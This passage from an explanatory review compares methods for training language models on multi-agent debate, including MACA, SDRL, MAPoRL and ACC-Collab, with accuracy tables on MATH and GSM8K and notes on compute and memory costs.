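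Discussion also makes the agents' answers more alike, which weakens the final vote. If ρ is the correlation between agents' answers, N agents are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7. The theory therefore predicts early gains that soon level off or reverse. Only experiments can confirm its assumption that training can raise δ.

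### Training on the group's majority

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), which needs no answer key. One version uses DPO.

1. Three copies of a model answer a question independently.
2. Each copy reads the other two answers and writes a revised one.
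3. The program takes the most common revised answer as the label. Responses that reach it count as preferred, and the others count as rejected.
4. The model trains on these pairs, with the other copies' first answers still in the prompt.

The majority answer, which MACA uses as its training label, can be wrong. In one debate, three untrained copies of a model had to work out when travellers should leave home for an 8 pm flight if the journey took an hour and they had to check in two hours early. One copy correctly answered 5 pm, another 7 pm and the third 9 pm. After reading the others' answers, the second copy switched to 9 pm, which became the majority answer. Under MACA's rule, training would favour that answer, even though 9 pm is an hour after the flight leaves.

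Majority responses were correct often enough to be useful, at 68.0 percent in a sample of 742 problems, compared with 28.1 percent for minority responses. Training on 1,500 questions raised the MATH accuracy of three debating copies of Llama-8B from 32.8 to 59.7 percent, and that of one copy answering alone from 22.9 to 46.0 percent.

To find out how much of this came from discussion, Samanta and colleagues also trained models on a vote taken before the copies read each other's answers. The table shows the accuracy of a single model after DPO on each kind of label.

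| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the vote before discussion | Trained on the vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 9.4% | 11.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 40.2% | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 39.8% | 39.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 36.0% | 39.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.4% | 42.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 72.8% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 76.4% | 82.3% | 83.7% |
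| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 67.8% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

Discussion scored higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of about 7.5 points, but it also used more compute. Training on the earlier vote took 0.075 to 0.58 GPU-hours, while training with discussion took 0.73 to 1.68, roughly three to ten times as much. Discussion also used six responses per question, compared with three for the plain vote. A vote among six independent answers would be a fairer baseline.

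The choice of algorithm affected compute use even more. Online reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the earlier vote took 2.2 to 7.7 GPU-hours. It slightly beat MACA in two of the eight comparisons but lowered Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 67.8 to 54.3 percent. Debate with an offline method therefore used less compute than single-agent training with GRPO.

The gains also depend on a tight limit of 256 tokens per response. With that limit, the untrained Qwen-2B solved 10.4 percent of the MATH problems, and training on three datasets added 12.2 points. Doubling the limit to 512 tokens raised the untrained model's score to 32.8 percent, a larger improvement than training had produced. Samanta and colleagues attribute most of the gains to better reasoning. At 512 tokens, training still added 15.6 points on MATH for Qwen-2B and 6.4 for Llama-3B, but Llama-3B's score on GSM8K fell by 0.2 points.

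In another test, the researchers labeled responses with the answer key instead of the consensus. With DPO, the consensus labels produced the more accurate single model in six of eight cases. Imperfect labels are unlikely to teach mathematics better than correct ones, so both kinds of label probably also taught the models to finish within the limit and put the answer in the required format.

Including the other copies' answers in the training prompts helped mainly when the trained models debated again. Across eight model-benchmark pairs, it raised the average accuracy of individual revised answers from 55.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy before discussion was 51.9 percent without those answers in training and 51.5 percent with them. A developer deploying one model without debate could apparently leave the other copies' answers out of the training prompts.

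*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) also trains a single model on records of debates, without known answers. The agents are prompted to reflect on, critique and refine their reasoning. Across six open models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.92 percent on GSM-PLUS, a harder version of GSM8K, and by 5.8 percent on the other benchmarks. These averages combine the effects of debate and of training a model on its own output. Separating the two requires a comparison like the one with votes taken before and after discussion.

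### One model that learns to solve and to revise

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), the method in *Learning from Self-Debate*, uses known answers, so the right comparison is ordinary RLVR. For each question, the model writes eight solutions, and a program marks each as right or wrong. The program picks two of them, preferably one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. It presents one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The model must identify where they conflict, criticise the faulty steps and give a final answer. The model writes several such responses, and a single update trains it on both these responses and the original solutions.

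Liu, Chen and colleagues compared this with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same questions and models. The table gives average accuracy on the four benchmarks.

| Model and training | One answer | Vote of five | Five agents after one round of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, alone, 200 steps | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, with self-debate, 125 steps | – | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, with self-debate, 200 steps | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
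| Qwen3-8B, alone, 200 steps | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, with self-debate, 200 steps | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Over the 200-step runs, self-debate generated 50% more responses than ordinary training. Each step of ordinary training produced eight solutions to each of 256 questions, or 2,048 responses. Self-debate added eight responses to each of 128 debate prompts, or 1,024 per step.

The 125-step run is a much fairer test. It generated about 384,000 responses, compared with about 410,000 for ordinary training (excluding questions the algorithm drew but discarded), though its debate prompts were longer because each contained two full solutions. On these roughly equal budgets, the model trained with self-debate scored 2.9 points higher after discussion but 1 point lower in a plain vote. The 1-point difference means little, since the benchmarks include two AIME exams with only 30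 problems each. Still, for the 4-billion-parameter model, there is no evidence here that self-debate improves independent problem-solving on a similar budget. The larger gain for the 8-billion-parameter model is more promising, but it comes from a run with the bigger budget.

The extra cost falls as training proceeds. The model learned most from debate prompts early on, because it later answered so many of them correctly every time that they provided no training signal.

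### Training several models together

Two other projects trained whole teams. In MAPoRL, by Park, Han and colleagues (2025), two agents discuss a problem over three turns. A verifier, trained on solutions to questions with known answers, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. An agent's reward combines the score of its own answer with the scores of later answers that its response could influence, so it can be rewarded for helping its partner.

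Park and colleagues argue that both partners need to learn. In their simplified two-turn game, working independently earns R_ind per turn, contributing a partial idea earns a smaller R_col, and successful collaboration earns R_syn. If the partner collaborates with probability π, collaborating pays only when

(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col

With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 for R_syn, R_ind and R_col, a model benefits from collaborating only if its partner collaborates at least half the time. A model trained with an uncooperative partner therefore learns to ignore that partner.

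The experiments with language models do show better teamwork. After training on a language-inference task, three copies of the 3.4-billion-parameter Phi-3 raised their accuracy on GSM8K from 67.7 to 72.0 percent over three turns of discussion, while untrained copies fell from 67.7 to 64.0 percent. But a copy working alone performed about the same after training on GSM8K itself. It scored 60.9 percent before training and 60.4 or 61.1 percent afterward, depending on the turn it had trained for.

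As a cheaper alternative, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate 1,280 good discussions. This lowered accuracy by about 11 points, though reinforcement learning used more data (12,800 questions). None of the five main experiments included the most informative baseline, a single agent trained by reinforcement learning with the same verifier.

ACC-Collab, by Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), trains an actor that answers and a critic that gives feedback. To collect training pairs, the researchers steer some responses towards the correct answer and others towards a wrong one. They then simulate another round of discussion several times to estimate how each response changes the chance of a correct final answer. They use DPO to train the critic first and then the actor.

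The following averages for five question-answering benchmarks are calculated from their results. All the models went through five rounds of discussion at test time.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning of one model | Trained actor, untrained critic | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.9% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.1% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.4% | 72.8% | 72.7% |

Most of the gain remained when the trained actor worked with an untrained critic, so a developer could train only the actor in these cooperative games. Training the critic as well added 0.5 points for Llama, 1.3 for Mistral and nothing for Gemma. A second round of training raised Mistral to 78.5 percent but barely changed the other two. The team again had the advantage of more training compute, because ordinary fine-tuning needs neither the steered responses nor the repeated simulations.

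### Keeping one base model in memory

SDRL and the method of Srivastava and colleagues each train one set of weights, so they don't need to keep several learners in memory. Liu, Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage over training whole teams, which costs more and is harder to deploy.

Teams can avoid much of that memory use with adapters. MAPoRL's agents, trained on eight A100 GPUs, each added less than 0.2 percent to the parameters of a shared base model, and MACA's clones used adapters too. Park and colleagues limited their experiments with different base models, such as Phi-3 paired with Llama-3-8B, to two agents and two turns because both models had to fit in memory at once.

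Sharing weights offers little further saving for debate before a judge, where most experiments already do it.
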